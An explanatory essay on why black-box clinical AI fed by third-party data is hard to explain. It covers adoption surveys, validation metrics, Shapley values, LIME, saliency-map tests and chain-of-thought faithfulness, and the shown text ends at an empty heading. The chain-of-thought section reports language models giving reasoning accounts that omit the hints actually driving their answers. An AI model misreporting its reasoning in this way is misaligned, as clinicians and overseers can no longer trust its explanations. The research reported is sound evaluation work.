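# Black-box clinical AI built on third-party data: why its decisions are hard to explain and what clinicians are asked to trust

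## Clinical AI systems and where their data come from

Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals patient-specific information or recommendations for care. Older systems warn a doctor that two drugs interact, or that a dose is too high for a child's weight, by following rules that a pharmacist could write out on paper. Clinical AI systems do similar work with a statistical model instead of written rules. One kind uses a hospital patient's pulse, blood results and age to estimate the chance that she is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the largest US vendor of hospital record systems, sells such a model. Others estimate the chance that a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days, or mark a suspicious patch on a scan. More recently, hospitals have added generative systems, which write text such as summaries of long charts.

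Clinical AI systems usually give advice, and a clinician decides whether to act on it, often without knowing how the system produced it. A system is a black box if the person relying on it can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Many clinical systems are also proprietary, meaning that the owner withholds the design, the weights or the data as commercial property. US law treats only some of this software as a medical device. Congress drew that line in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency currently interprets it.

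### How many hospitals use them

The best official figures come from the United States. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found that 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. They counted only models that work inside the electronic health record, the software that holds the patient's chart. They included traditional statistical methods as well as machine learning, so not all of these hospitals necessarily use black-box models. Among the hospitals that used predictive AI, about nine in ten used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, and fewer than half used it to recommend treatments. Use for billing grew fastest, from 36% to 61%.

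Chang and colleagues found predictive AI in 86% of hospitals that belong to a larger system but in 37% of independent ones. About half of hospitals answered the survey behind these figures, usually through the chief information officer, and the analysts weighted the answers to correct for who replied. Researchers who used a different American Hospital Association survey for the same year put adoption much lower, at 34% among nonprofit hospitals, according to TechTarget's *Does private equity ownership impact hospital AI adoption?* The gap is too wide for sampling error and is most likely due to differences in the survey questions.

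Generative AI started later and spread fast. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals used it in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to use it within a year. A later national study states its main finding in its title, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. A hospital may use it in only some areas, though. HIT Consultant (2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which about 30% of health systems ran generative AI at scale in selected areas and 2% ran it across the whole organization. Among doctors, 81% used AI in 2026, up from 38% in 2023, according to American Medical Association figures reported in TechTarget's *How health systems are winning over late adopters of AI scribes*. Those figures cover AI of any kind, including note-taking tools.

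### Training data and live data

To train a predictive model, developers gather the records of past patients whose outcome they already know. Each record becomes a row of inputs (age, blood pressure, number of earlier admissions) and a label (readmitted within 30 days, or not). Logistic regression, one of the simplest models in common use, gives every input *x* a weight *w* and turns the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

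p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

The training software compares the predicted probabilities with what happened and repeatedly adjusts the weights (and the constant *b*) to reduce the error, until further changes bring no improvement. A deep neural network is trained in much the same way, but it has thousands or millions of weights arranged in layers, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. A large language model is trained to predict the next word of a text and has billions of weights. The developer ships a set of numbers that fitted past cases, without any accompanying reasons.

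Live data are what the finished model receives about the patient being treated, and they differ from the training data in important ways. A developer may train on billing codes, which hospital coders assign after discharge and which therefore do not exist on the day of admission. Or the training hospital may have run a certain blood test on everyone with a fever, while the hospital that bought the model runs it only on the sickest patients, so a missing result has a different meaning at each hospital. Hospitals therefore need to test a model locally. MedTech Dive noted in its coverage of hospital AI that a model built on certain datasets may not work in a different setting.

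### Third-party data feeds

A third-party data feed supplies a clinical system with data or scores from an organization other than the one treating the patient. A feed can provide the training data, the live data or both. The table lists the main types, with an example of each.

| Feed | What arrives | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy dispensing records | Drug, quantity, date, prescriber | A state prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP), a database of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense, supplies records to NarxCare, an opioid risk score |
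| Insurance claims | Codes for the diagnoses and procedures that a provider billed | A health plan predicts which members will need costly care next year |
| Records exchanged between hospitals | Discharge summaries, allergies, test results | An emergency department retrieves a summary from a hospital in another state |
| Wearables | Pulse, heart rhythm, steps, sleep | A watch sends an irregular pulse reading to a heart clinic |
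| Purchased social or consumer data | Address history, estimated income, household details | A model for missed appointments includes an estimate of whether the patient owns a car |
| Scores computed by other firms | A single number or a color band | A readmission model takes another company's frailty score as one of its inputs |
| Hosted language models | Text written on an outside company's servers | The chart goes out, and a summary or a draft reply comes back |

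Most of these records were created for other purposes. Providers file claims to get paid by insurers, so a claim lists what the provider billed, which is close to what the patient had but not the same. A score from another firm is already the output of a model, so a hospital that feeds it into a second model puts one black box inside another. With a hosted language model, data go both to and from the outside company. HIT Consultant describes drafting assistants inside the health record that write a first reply for the clinician to review. If an outside company runs the model, that company can also change it.

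The survey figures above do not show how common these practices are. Chang and colleagues asked who had developed hospitals' models. Of the hospitals using predictive AI, 80% had models from their record-system vendor, 52% had models from other companies and 50% had built some themselves. A model from the record-system vendor may still run on pharmacy or claims data from elsewhere. The American Hospital Association (2026) has included AI, hospitals' participation in exchange networks and patients' social needs in the same annual questionnaire, so better figures on some of the data feeds may follow.

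There is little doubt that third-party data feeds affect how well a system performs. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) cites a list by Gerke and colleagues of external factors that shape a medical AI system's results. The list includes insurers' payment decisions, court rulings, the quality of data from third-party providers, and other firms' proprietary algorithms.

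### One prescription, followed through the chain

Food makers keep batch numbers for what they buy and sell, so when someone finds a contaminated ingredient, they can trace it to its source and recall the products that contain it. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, take this as their model and observe that the equivalent for AI is still under development. They sort the organizations that handle data into creators, who record it; hosts, who store it; aggregators, who define collections of it; and users, who select a collection and do something with it, such as train a model. Their definition of data covers both the training set and whatever a system draws on when it is used. Their scheme is a proposal for critical uses of AI in general, and nobody has yet tried it on a hospital's systems, but it fits the clinical case well.

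A hypothetical 70-year-old woman with heart failure fills a prescription for her heart tablets in March, and her insurer pays. In June she fills the next one at a different pharmacy, where a discount card makes it cheaper to pay cash. In August she comes to hospital short of breath.

The two pharmacies created the data. Each can see the prescription it filled, and neither needs to know that a model later uses the data. The insurer has a claim for March but none for June. A data supplier buys claims from many insurers, matches them to individuals by name, birth date and address, and standardizes the drug names. Its staff can see a long history of purchases but not the patient's chart, and in that history a patient who paid cash looks the same as one who stopped taking her tablets.

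The model maker buys the patient's history, works out from it how regularly she takes her medicine, and combines that with other inputs into a readmission score. Only people at this company can inspect the model's weights and training data. They never meet the patient, and they learn whether she was readmitted only if the hospital tells them.

The record-system vendor then displays the score on a screen. TechTarget's *ONC issues final data brief on EHR adoption, highlights market consolidation* reports that by 2024 three developers supplied record systems to four in five US hospitals, and Epic alone supplied half. A vendor that built the model can also see its weights, but one that only displays another firm's score can see little more than the score.

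The hospital has the contract, the chart, a log of past scores and, in time, the outcomes. It usually lacks the model's weights, but it can still usefully count how often a high score preceded a readmission. The clinician can see the patient and a score, such as 82 out of 100, perhaps with "medication adherence" listed as a contributing factor. She could ask the patient about the June tablets if she knew the score depended on them.

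Sheh and Geappen remark that end-users tend to carry the most risk and liability but have the least information and the least power to control that risk. In this example, the clinician would need answers from the model maker, the data supplier, the insurer and a pharmacy to trace one number to its source. Sheh and Geappen's scheme has the modest practical aim of showing people whom to ask.

### Burrell's three sources of opacity

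A system is opaque when people cannot find out why it gave an output. Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity in *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about spam filters, fraud detection, credit scoring and similar systems that sort people or messages. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is lack of technical knowledge, because most people cannot read code even when it is public. The third comes from the way machine learning works and the scale at which it has to run to be useful.

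The three causes of opacity have different remedies. Disclosure ends secrecy, and training, or an expert whom the hospital trusts, makes up for missing knowledge. Neither remedy does much about scale and complexity, because an engineer with full access to a large network can look at every weight and still be unable to explain why a particular patient scored 82. Hatherley and colleagues identify the same three causes in medicine and consider scale and complexity the deepest, describing it as a mismatch between how people reason and how mathematical optimization works across a great many variables at once.

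Opacity therefore depends on the observer. The clinician in the example faces all three forms, while the model maker's engineers face only complexity. If the readmission score were a logistic regression with ten inputs, even complexity would largely disappear, and the hospital could not see how the score was calculated simply because the company chose not to publish the ten weights. Third-party feeds add a difficulty that Burrell's list does not cover, because they may lack provenance, the record of where data came from and what was done to it. Without that record, the clinician could not discover that the gap in June was a cash sale, even with a published formula and a statistician to read it.

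### Explaining an output, describing a model, showing that it works

People who call for transparency in clinical AI may want different things. Some may want to know why a particular patient got a particular score. Others may want a general description of the model, including its inputs, the population its training data came from, and its intended use. Others may want evidence that it works, meaning that patients with high scores have the predicted outcome more often. Any one of these can be available without the others. For example, clinicians might get an accurate explanation of a score from a model that predicts poorly, or use a model that has passed every test but that nobody can explain.

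Hatherley and colleagues also distinguish explanation, an account of why a system reached a judgment, from justification, an account of why the judgment is a good one. Their example is a breast scan on which software highlights the areas that led it to classify the patient as high risk. They argue that a physician who disagrees with the classification has gained little reason to change her mind, even if the highlighted areas look sensible. That seems right, because she can know where the software found its signal without knowing how often such signals are correct.

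Validation, and external validation in particular, measures how often a clinical AI tool's outputs are correct. External validation tests the model on patients or sites other than those used to build it. The two main measures are sensitivity and positive predictive value, also called precision. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. If 50 of 1,000 patients have the condition, and the tool flags 100 people, including 25 of those 50, its sensitivity is 50% and its positive predictive value is 25%.

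| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 875 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 25 out of 50, or 50%. Positive predictive value is 25 out of 100, or 25%, so three in four alarms are false. The percentage of correct calls is much higher, at 90% (25 plus 875, out of 1,000), but it is close to worthless here because a tool that never flagged anybody would reach 95%.

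Both measures depend partly on where the alarm is set. Most tools produce a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which it triggers an alarm. A lower cut-off catches more sick patients, but usually a larger share of the alarms are false. Developers often avoid this choice by reporting the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. This is a useful summary, but a nurse cannot use it to work out how many of a night's alarms will be real.

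That also depends on how common the condition is. If the tool in the table were used at a hospital where 10 patients in 1,000 have the condition instead of 50, and it performed as well as before on both sick and healthy patients, it would catch 5 cases and raise about 78 false alarms. Its positive predictive value would drop from 25% to 6%. A vendor could therefore honestly quote 25% to a hospital that will get 6%.

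Hospitals can check the accuracy of their AI models themselves, and many report that they do. Chang and colleagues found that 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy in 2024, and 71% had evaluated all or most. Another 15% did not know, although the survey was meant to be answered by the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

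A system that is accurate in a local test may still not improve patients' health. Hatherley and colleagues, following the philosopher Thomas Grote, note that better diagnosis does not by itself establish better outcomes. An alarm helps only if it reaches someone in time, that person believes it, and an effective treatment exists.

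## Complex models and the methods used to explain them

A published model is no longer secret, but it can still be complex, and complexity varies widely between kinds of model. For models that people cannot follow, researchers have developed post hoc explanations, which are accounts of an output generated afterward, either by a separate method or by the model itself in words. Researchers have also tested these explanations for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed.

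### From a bedside score to a language model

CURB-65, a bedside score for pneumonia, gives a patient one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. A doctor who gets a total of four knows which four criteria the patient met. She also knows that the score leaves out the patient's oxygen level, and she can allow for that.

The first medical AI programs were fairly easy to follow. As Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) recount in *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI*, developers wrote expert knowledge into chains of if-then statements, and the programs could show the steps behind each conclusion. These programs failed on sufficiently complex problems, and developers moved to machine learning.

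Logistic regression replaces whole points with decimal weights. Each input still has a fixed effect, so a weight of 0.7 on confusion doubles the odds of death whatever the other inputs are. A person can follow ten such weights, but two hundred are much harder to follow, especially when inputs move together. For example, urea and creatinine both rise when the kidneys fail, so the model can split the weight between them in many ways that fit the data about equally well, and may even give one a negative weight.

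Boosted trees do not give each input a fixed effect. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions (is the patient over 70? is her urea above 10?) that ends in a number. The training software builds one small tree, measures its errors, adds another tree to correct them, and repeats this hundreds of times. The prediction is the sum of all the trees. Anyone can read a single tree, but the sum contains interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. For example, a pulse of 90 is unremarkable in most patients but more worrying in someone who takes a drug that slows the heart. With 30 inputs there are 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible triples, and a boosted model can use any of them.

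Deep networks are harder still to explain because they compute their own unnamed intermediate features. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a standard image network, DenseNet-121, to look for 14 findings on chest X-rays. The network reduces an image of 320 by 320 pixels to a grid of 10 by 10 positions, with 1,024 numbers at each position. To score a finding, it averages each of the 1,024 numbers across the grid and takes a weighted sum of the averages. This last step is essentially a logistic regression. A doctor could read the weights, but they apply to patterns that emerged in training, none of which is labeled "enlarged heart" or "fluid at the base of the lung".

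Large language models process text as fragments of words, and a long hospital chart contains many thousands of them. The effect of almost every fragment depends on the text around it. For example, "no" reverses the meaning of "chest pain" when it comes directly before the phrase, but is irrelevant to the phrase when it appears a page later. Unlike the other models, a language model can write an explanation of its answer.

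### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Feature attribution is a post hoc explanation that assigns each input a share of the output. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which economists devised to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players of a cooperative game. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from two findings, A and B. The risk is 10% with neither finding, 20% with A alone, 10% with B alone and 50% with both. A patient has both findings, and her doctor wants to know how much each contributed to the 40-percentage-point increase.

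The method adds the findings one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much the risk rises at each step. If A comes first, A adds 10 points and B then adds 30. If B comes first, B adds nothing and A then adds 40. A finding's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across the orders, so A gets (10 + 40) / 2 = 25 points and B gets (30 + 0) / 2 = 15. The values always add up to the total rise in risk, here 40 points.

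For *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where *v(S)* is the prediction when only the inputs in the set *S* are present, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

A doctor who sees "A +25, B +15" on her screen learns something useful. Both findings raised the score, and A raised it more. If she knows that someone entered A by mistake, she has good reason to distrust the result. But she cannot tell from the two numbers that B has no effect at all without A. Of the 40 points, 10 come from A alone and 30 from the combination, and the method splits those 30 equally between the two findings. A quite different model, in which the findings do not interact, gives the same explanation:

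| Findings present | Risk if the findings interact | Risk if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| A alone | 20% | 35% |
| B alone | 10% | 25% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |
| **Shapley values** | **A 25, B 15** | **A 25, B 15** |

If B turns out to be the charting error, the corrected risk is 35% in the model without the interaction and 20% in the model with it. Subtracting B's 15 points from 50% therefore gives a figure that is far too high for the second model. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same general criticism of attribution methods, which identify the features that most influenced a prediction but not the associations the model learned. Attributions also describe the model, not the patient's body. If B is a low sodium level, correcting the sodium will lower the predicted risk but may not make the patient safer.

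In practice the calculation needs two shortcuts. Thirty inputs have more than a billion possible subsets, so SHAP, a widely used family of methods, usually estimates the shares for complex models from a sample of subsets. Most models also cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from a reference group, and every share depends on who is in that group. An age of 80 may account for many points when the reference group is the general adult population and almost none when it is other patients on a geriatric ward.

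LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each one, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. For an X-ray, the altered copies have patches blacked out. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 copies for each explanation.

For the patient with both findings, LIME might halve a copy's weight for each finding removed, which would assign 30 points to A and 20 to B. SHAP gives equal weight to A's effect with B present (40) and without it (10), whereas LIME gives twice as much weight to the effect with B present because those copies are closer to the actual patient. LIME's shares add up to 50, although the risk rose by only 40, because no straight-line formula can reproduce the interaction. Both answers are arithmetically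 correct, and a doctor who saw both would have no way to choose between them.

### Heat maps and the tests they passed and failed

For an image, the equivalent of a list of shares is a saliency map, or heat map, which colors the areas that mattered most to the output. The simplest kind colors each pixel by its gradient, which is how much the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Guided backpropagation, a variant, discards negative values during the calculation. Grad-CAM, a common choice in medical imaging, works on the network's final grid. It weights each channel (one of the 1,024 numbers at each position, in DenseNet-121) by its effect on the score, adds up the weighted channels at each position and keeps only the positive totals. Software then stretches the 10-by-10 result over the whole X-ray, which is why these maps look blurry.

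Saliency maps are persuasive when they highlight plausible parts of an image, and for several years researchers judged new methods largely by how good the maps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a harder test, reasoning that a map that explains a trained network should change when the network is damaged. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downward, and compared the maps before and after. In a separate test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

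Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, since their maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the model's layers. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, and their maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomized. Those maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without any training. Some other methods gave numerically different maps after randomization, but a person could still make out the bird in the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that visual inspection is a poor guide to whether a map explains a model. They added that if a map does not change after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it cannot have explained the relation between scan and diagnosis.

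*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the weight-randomization test depend on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on purpose-built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. A failure may therefore partly reflect the choice of test images. A pass is also weak evidence, because it only rules out a map that is unrelated to the network.

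Medical images allow a more direct test, since radiologists can outline the disease. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared heat maps with such outlines and had other radiologists mark the same findings for comparison. They tested seven saliency methods on 10 conditions, and all seven did worse than the radiologists, according to Ridley's report, *Solving the 'black box'*. For Grad-CAM, the gap was widest where the abnormality was small or had a complicated shape, which are presumably also the cases where someone reading the X-ray would most like help.

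A heat map that misses the tumor may be an inaccurate account of a network that used the tumor, or an accurate account of one that used something else, such as a hospital's marker in the corner of the film. The benchmark cannot distinguish these cases, which makes it unreliable as a test of faithfulness. It does show that a radiologist should not treat the colored area as the location of the disease.

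In 2026, Chapagai and colleagues used the same benchmark and also examined a question closer to clinical practice, whether a reader can use a heat map to tell that a particular output is wrong. They trained DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They tested both models on 25,554 images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 yes-or-no decisions per model. On the Stanford benchmark, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet and 38.1% with the transformer. The point that radiologists marked as most representative fell inside the outline for 88.8%.

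Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the two models flagged were false alarms. For each flagged finding, Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly the heat map concentrated on the chest by dividing the share of attribution inside the chest region by the share of the image that the region covered. An evenly spread map scored 1. They then tested how well this ratio distinguished correct flags from false alarms, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. At the NIH hospital, it scored 0.484 for DenseNet and 0.524 for the transformer. The model's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the cut-off, did better, at 0.646 and 0.660. Adding the ratio to an error detector based on confidence never improved it by more than 0.011.

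Heat maps sometimes made DenseNet's errors harder to detect. At the NIH hospital, maps that concentrated more on the chest were associated with slightly more errors after accounting for the model's confidence, whereas in Hanoi they were associated with fewer. An error detector tuned at the NIH hospital therefore performed worse in Hanoi. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet's flags were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced that to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centered maps reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH hospital, selecting flags by their maps was slightly worse than keeping them all.

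The likely reason is that a confident false alarm comes from a pattern that resembles disease and, like real disease, lies in the chest. Chapagai and colleagues also point out that in a network built like DenseNet, the full map behind Grad-CAM, summed over all positions, equals the score apart from two constants. The map therefore rearranges the evidence behind the score and can't serve as an independent check on it. Both networks had passed the weight-randomization test, so a heat map can depend entirely on what a network learned and still be useless for spotting its mistakes.

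The study covered only one way of summarizing a map, and its two models were built for research, not for sale. It also found that, for DenseNet, Grad-CAM and SHAP largely agreed on which flags had chest-centered explanations, with rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.79 (1 would be perfect agreement), but LIME's correlations with them ranged from 0.06 to 0.45. For the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately, and Grad-CAM agreed poorly with both. These correlations may overstate agreement, because two maps can be equally concentrated on the chest while highlighting opposite lungs. A vendor's choice of explanation method therefore partly determines what the radiologist sees.

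### A language model's account of its own reasoning

Developers can ask a language model to reason step by step before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought. The written reasoning becomes part of the model's input, so it can influence the answer, which a heat map cannot do. But the input still includes the original question, and the model may answer from that without using the written steps.

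Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give four criteria for faithful reasoning. Replacing any step with its opposite should change the answer. The answer should depend on the stated steps and not on something unstated. The text should mention every critical factor. The logic should also be sound, though they concede that this is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly and report it accurately. One of their examples comes from a study that traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate, much like looking up a remembered sum, with other features that did the addition. But when researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

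Many developers of medical AI nevertheless rely on a model's written reasoning, or chain-of-thought. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from 2024 and 2025. Of the 35 on medical AI, 14 (40%) relied on this reasoning as a true account of how the model works. The percentage is rough because the sample is small and a language model sorted the papers.

Afolabi and colleagues tested three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to give up to five reasoning steps and quote the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blanked out those words, one step at a time, and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

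They interpret this as a sign that the models justify answers after the fact. The result supports that less strongly than it appears to, because a good exam question contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and a careful doctor would also keep her answer if one clue disappeared. They also report that removals helped more often than they harmed, but this compares the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. The models first got few questions wrong (8 of 100 for ChatGPT), and overall accuracy fell slightly for all three.

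Their experiment with hints is more convincing. They added a line to each question that named an incorrect option as the correct answer. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy dropped by 65 to 74 percentage points. About half of Claude's explanations mentioned the hint, but almost none of ChatGPT's or Gemini's did. A doctor reading an explanation that omitted the hint would have found a medical argument for a wrong answer and no sign of where the answer came from. The hints were blunt, and they did not test a more realistic equivalent, such as a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter. They also tested for a different bias by giving the models worked examples in which the correct answer was always in position B, and the models did not drift toward B.

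Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran a larger test with 14 models and four sets of medical questions. They changed a clinical fact, for example from "reports fever" to "does not report fever", and checked whether the model's reasoning reflected the change. In one case they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic", but the model kept discussing the acute form and recommended the same drug. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of such changes affected neither the reasoning nor the answer.

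Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and found that the original answer remained defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer is not in itself a fault. It is more worrying that the reasoning mentioned the new fact in only about one case in ten. A model might have taken the fact into account without mentioning it, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this measure would miss that. They therefore also damaged the reasoning directly by cutting it short or by deleting, replacing and reordering steps. The typical change in accuracy was close to zero. Asking the nine general and medical open models for step-by-step reasoning also did not typically make them more accurate than asking for the answer alone.

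Most of the models in this study were small, and some performed poorly. One medical model got 24% of the questions right, about what guessing would achieve. Xu and colleagues kept only the answers from the three commercial models, so the 72.9% does not apply to them, although damaging their reasoning made no difference to accuracy either. Multiple-choice questions may also exaggerate the effect, because a model that has memorized a fact needs no reasoning to pick it from a list. The result might differ for a task such as calculating a drug dose from weight and kidney function.

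Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to how researchers interpret hint tests. They argue that any short text must leave out most of what happens inside a network, so an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. They worked mainly with three small models and non-medical questions. The standard test classed at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful, but other tests showed that many of them did affect the answer. When each model wrote 16 explanations instead of one, the chance that at least one mentioned a hint from "a Stanford professor" rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. The chance of a mention barely changed when the hint was hidden in the formatting.

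The distinction matters to researchers who want to know what chain-of-thought is. It helps a doctor less, because a doctor usually gets one explanation and needs to know whether a wrong note in the chart determined the answer, whatever the omission is called.

Training may make models rely more on the reasoning they write. The training method described in *CASE* (2026) raised one small model's combined faithfulness score from 0.54 to 0.72 and its accuracy from 61% to 77% on a set of general-knowledge questions, although one of the four measures behind the faithfulness score got worse. It is unknown whether these gains carry over to medicine. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical study that compared a model's written reasoning with its internal computations, although researchers have made this comparison for general questions.

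None of these experiments measured whether explanations help clinicians make better decisions, a question that only experiments with clinicians can settle. Chapagai and colleagues, for example, did not compare radiologists' readings of X-rays with and without heat maps. Xu and colleagues note that reasoning that did not produce an answer may still help a reader check that answer, for instance by citing a guideline the reader can look up. Conversely, a perfectly faithful explanation may be too long to read or may make a wrong answer more convincing.

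### Interpretable models and the question of accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that a post hoc explanation of a black-box model cannot be completely faithful to it. If it were, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the model. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly, so it does not need a separate explanation that could be wrong.

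Quinn and colleagues repeat the argument for medicine. Taken strictly, it proves only that an explanation leaves something out, which is true of every summary. Barez and colleagues, who set a strict standard, accept that an explanation can be faithful without covering every internal computation, as long as it gets the important causes right. Rudin's stronger, practical point is that a doctor using a black box has to trust both the model and the method that explains it. The tests on X-rays and exam questions give her little reason to trust the method.

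In the standard medical example, a model for patients with lung infections rated people with asthma as low-risk. Quinn and colleagues explain that those patients had received intensive treatment and done well, but the model had no information about the treatment. If doctors had used the model for triage, they could have sent such patients home. With an interpretable model, a doctor reviewing the formula would see that asthma lowered the predicted risk and object at once. A Shapley chart could reveal the same mistake, but only if someone looked at the chart of a patient with asthma and thought it odd.

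Defenders of complex models reply that simple ones are less accurate, and that an inaccurate model harms patients however clear it is. Rudin considers this trade-off largely a myth for data in columns with meaningful names, such as age, urea and number of earlier admissions. The pneumonia case, which Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, supports her. They built a model that gives each input its own curve and adds a limited number of two-way interactions, all of which a doctor can inspect as graphs. It predicted deaths about as well as black-box methods did on the same data.

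In 2019, Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues systematically reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression for clinical predictions. They found no average difference in performance in the comparisons at low risk of bias, and machine learning did better only in those at high risk of bias. Many of the data sets were small, though, which puts complex models at a disadvantage, so a vendor with millions of records might get better results from them.

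Newer studies often do not allow a fair comparison. Qi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, reviewed research up to August 2026 and found that claims of superiority are often hard to interpret because the studies lack external validation or a clinically relevant alternative for comparison. One study they list used scans and clinical data from 352 patients to predict survival in lung cancer. It reported an area under the curve of 0.955 for survival at one year, but had no independent external validation.

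Point scores cannot be calculated directly from the raw pixels of an image. Deep networks can interpret chest X-rays about as well as radiologists when the new images come from the hospitals that supplied the training data. Rudin's group has built image networks that compare parts of a new image with stored examples, so a reader can see which examples the network matched. This makes the last step easier to follow, but a network still computes the similarity.

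The accuracy that justifies using a black box also has to hold at other hospitals. At Stanford, DenseNet still ranked X-rays with fluid in the lungs (edema) well above those without, but at the cut-off chosen on NIH images it detected less than 1% of edema cases, compared with 42% at the NIH hospital. Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting the cut-offs on a local sample before use. A hospital could run an interpretable model on the same sample to see how much accuracy, if any, the black box adds.

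For a readmission score with ten or twenty named inputs, the vendor of a black box should have to justify using it instead of a simple formula. But a simple formula helps only if clinicians can understand its inputs.

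## How third-party data break the trail from output to evidence

Suppose a hospital uses a simple formula to estimate the chance that a patient will be back within 30 days. The formula has two inputs. L is 1 if a laboratory result is abnormal and 0 if it is normal. S is a score between 0 and 1 that the hospital buys from an outside company, which computes it from insurance claims and pharmacy records. The formula is a logistic regression:

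log-odds = −3 + L + 3S

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(log-odds))

In March a patient has an abnormal result and a score of 0.4. Her log-odds are −3 + 1 + 1.2 = −0.8, which is a risk of 31%. The hospital alerts a discharge nurse when the risk reaches 50%, so the nurse gets no alert. In April the supplier revises its method, and the same patient, with the same laboratory result and history, gets a score of 0.8. Her log-odds are now −3 + 1 + 2.4 = 0.4 and her risk is 60%, so the nurse gets an alert.

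The nurse can check every step of this arithmetic. An attribution method such as Shapley values would correctly attribute the whole increase to S. But it would give the same result if the supplier had kept its old method and the patient had made several emergency visits since March. The nurse can't tell from the formula or the attribution whether the patient is sicker or whether, as in this case, only the supplier's method has changed.

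The attribution can also change while the risk stays the same. In a formula like this one, an input's Shapley value in log-odds is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the reference group's average. Suppose the average score in March was 0.3 and one patient in five had an abnormal laboratory result. Measured against those averages, the patient's laboratory result (L) contributes 0.8 in April and the bought score (S) contributes 1.5, so the screen lists the score first. If the supplier has doubled everyone's score, the average is now 0.6. Once the hospital's staff update the reference group, S contributes 0.6 and L moves to the top of the list, although the patient's risk is still 60%.

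### Following the score back to the patient

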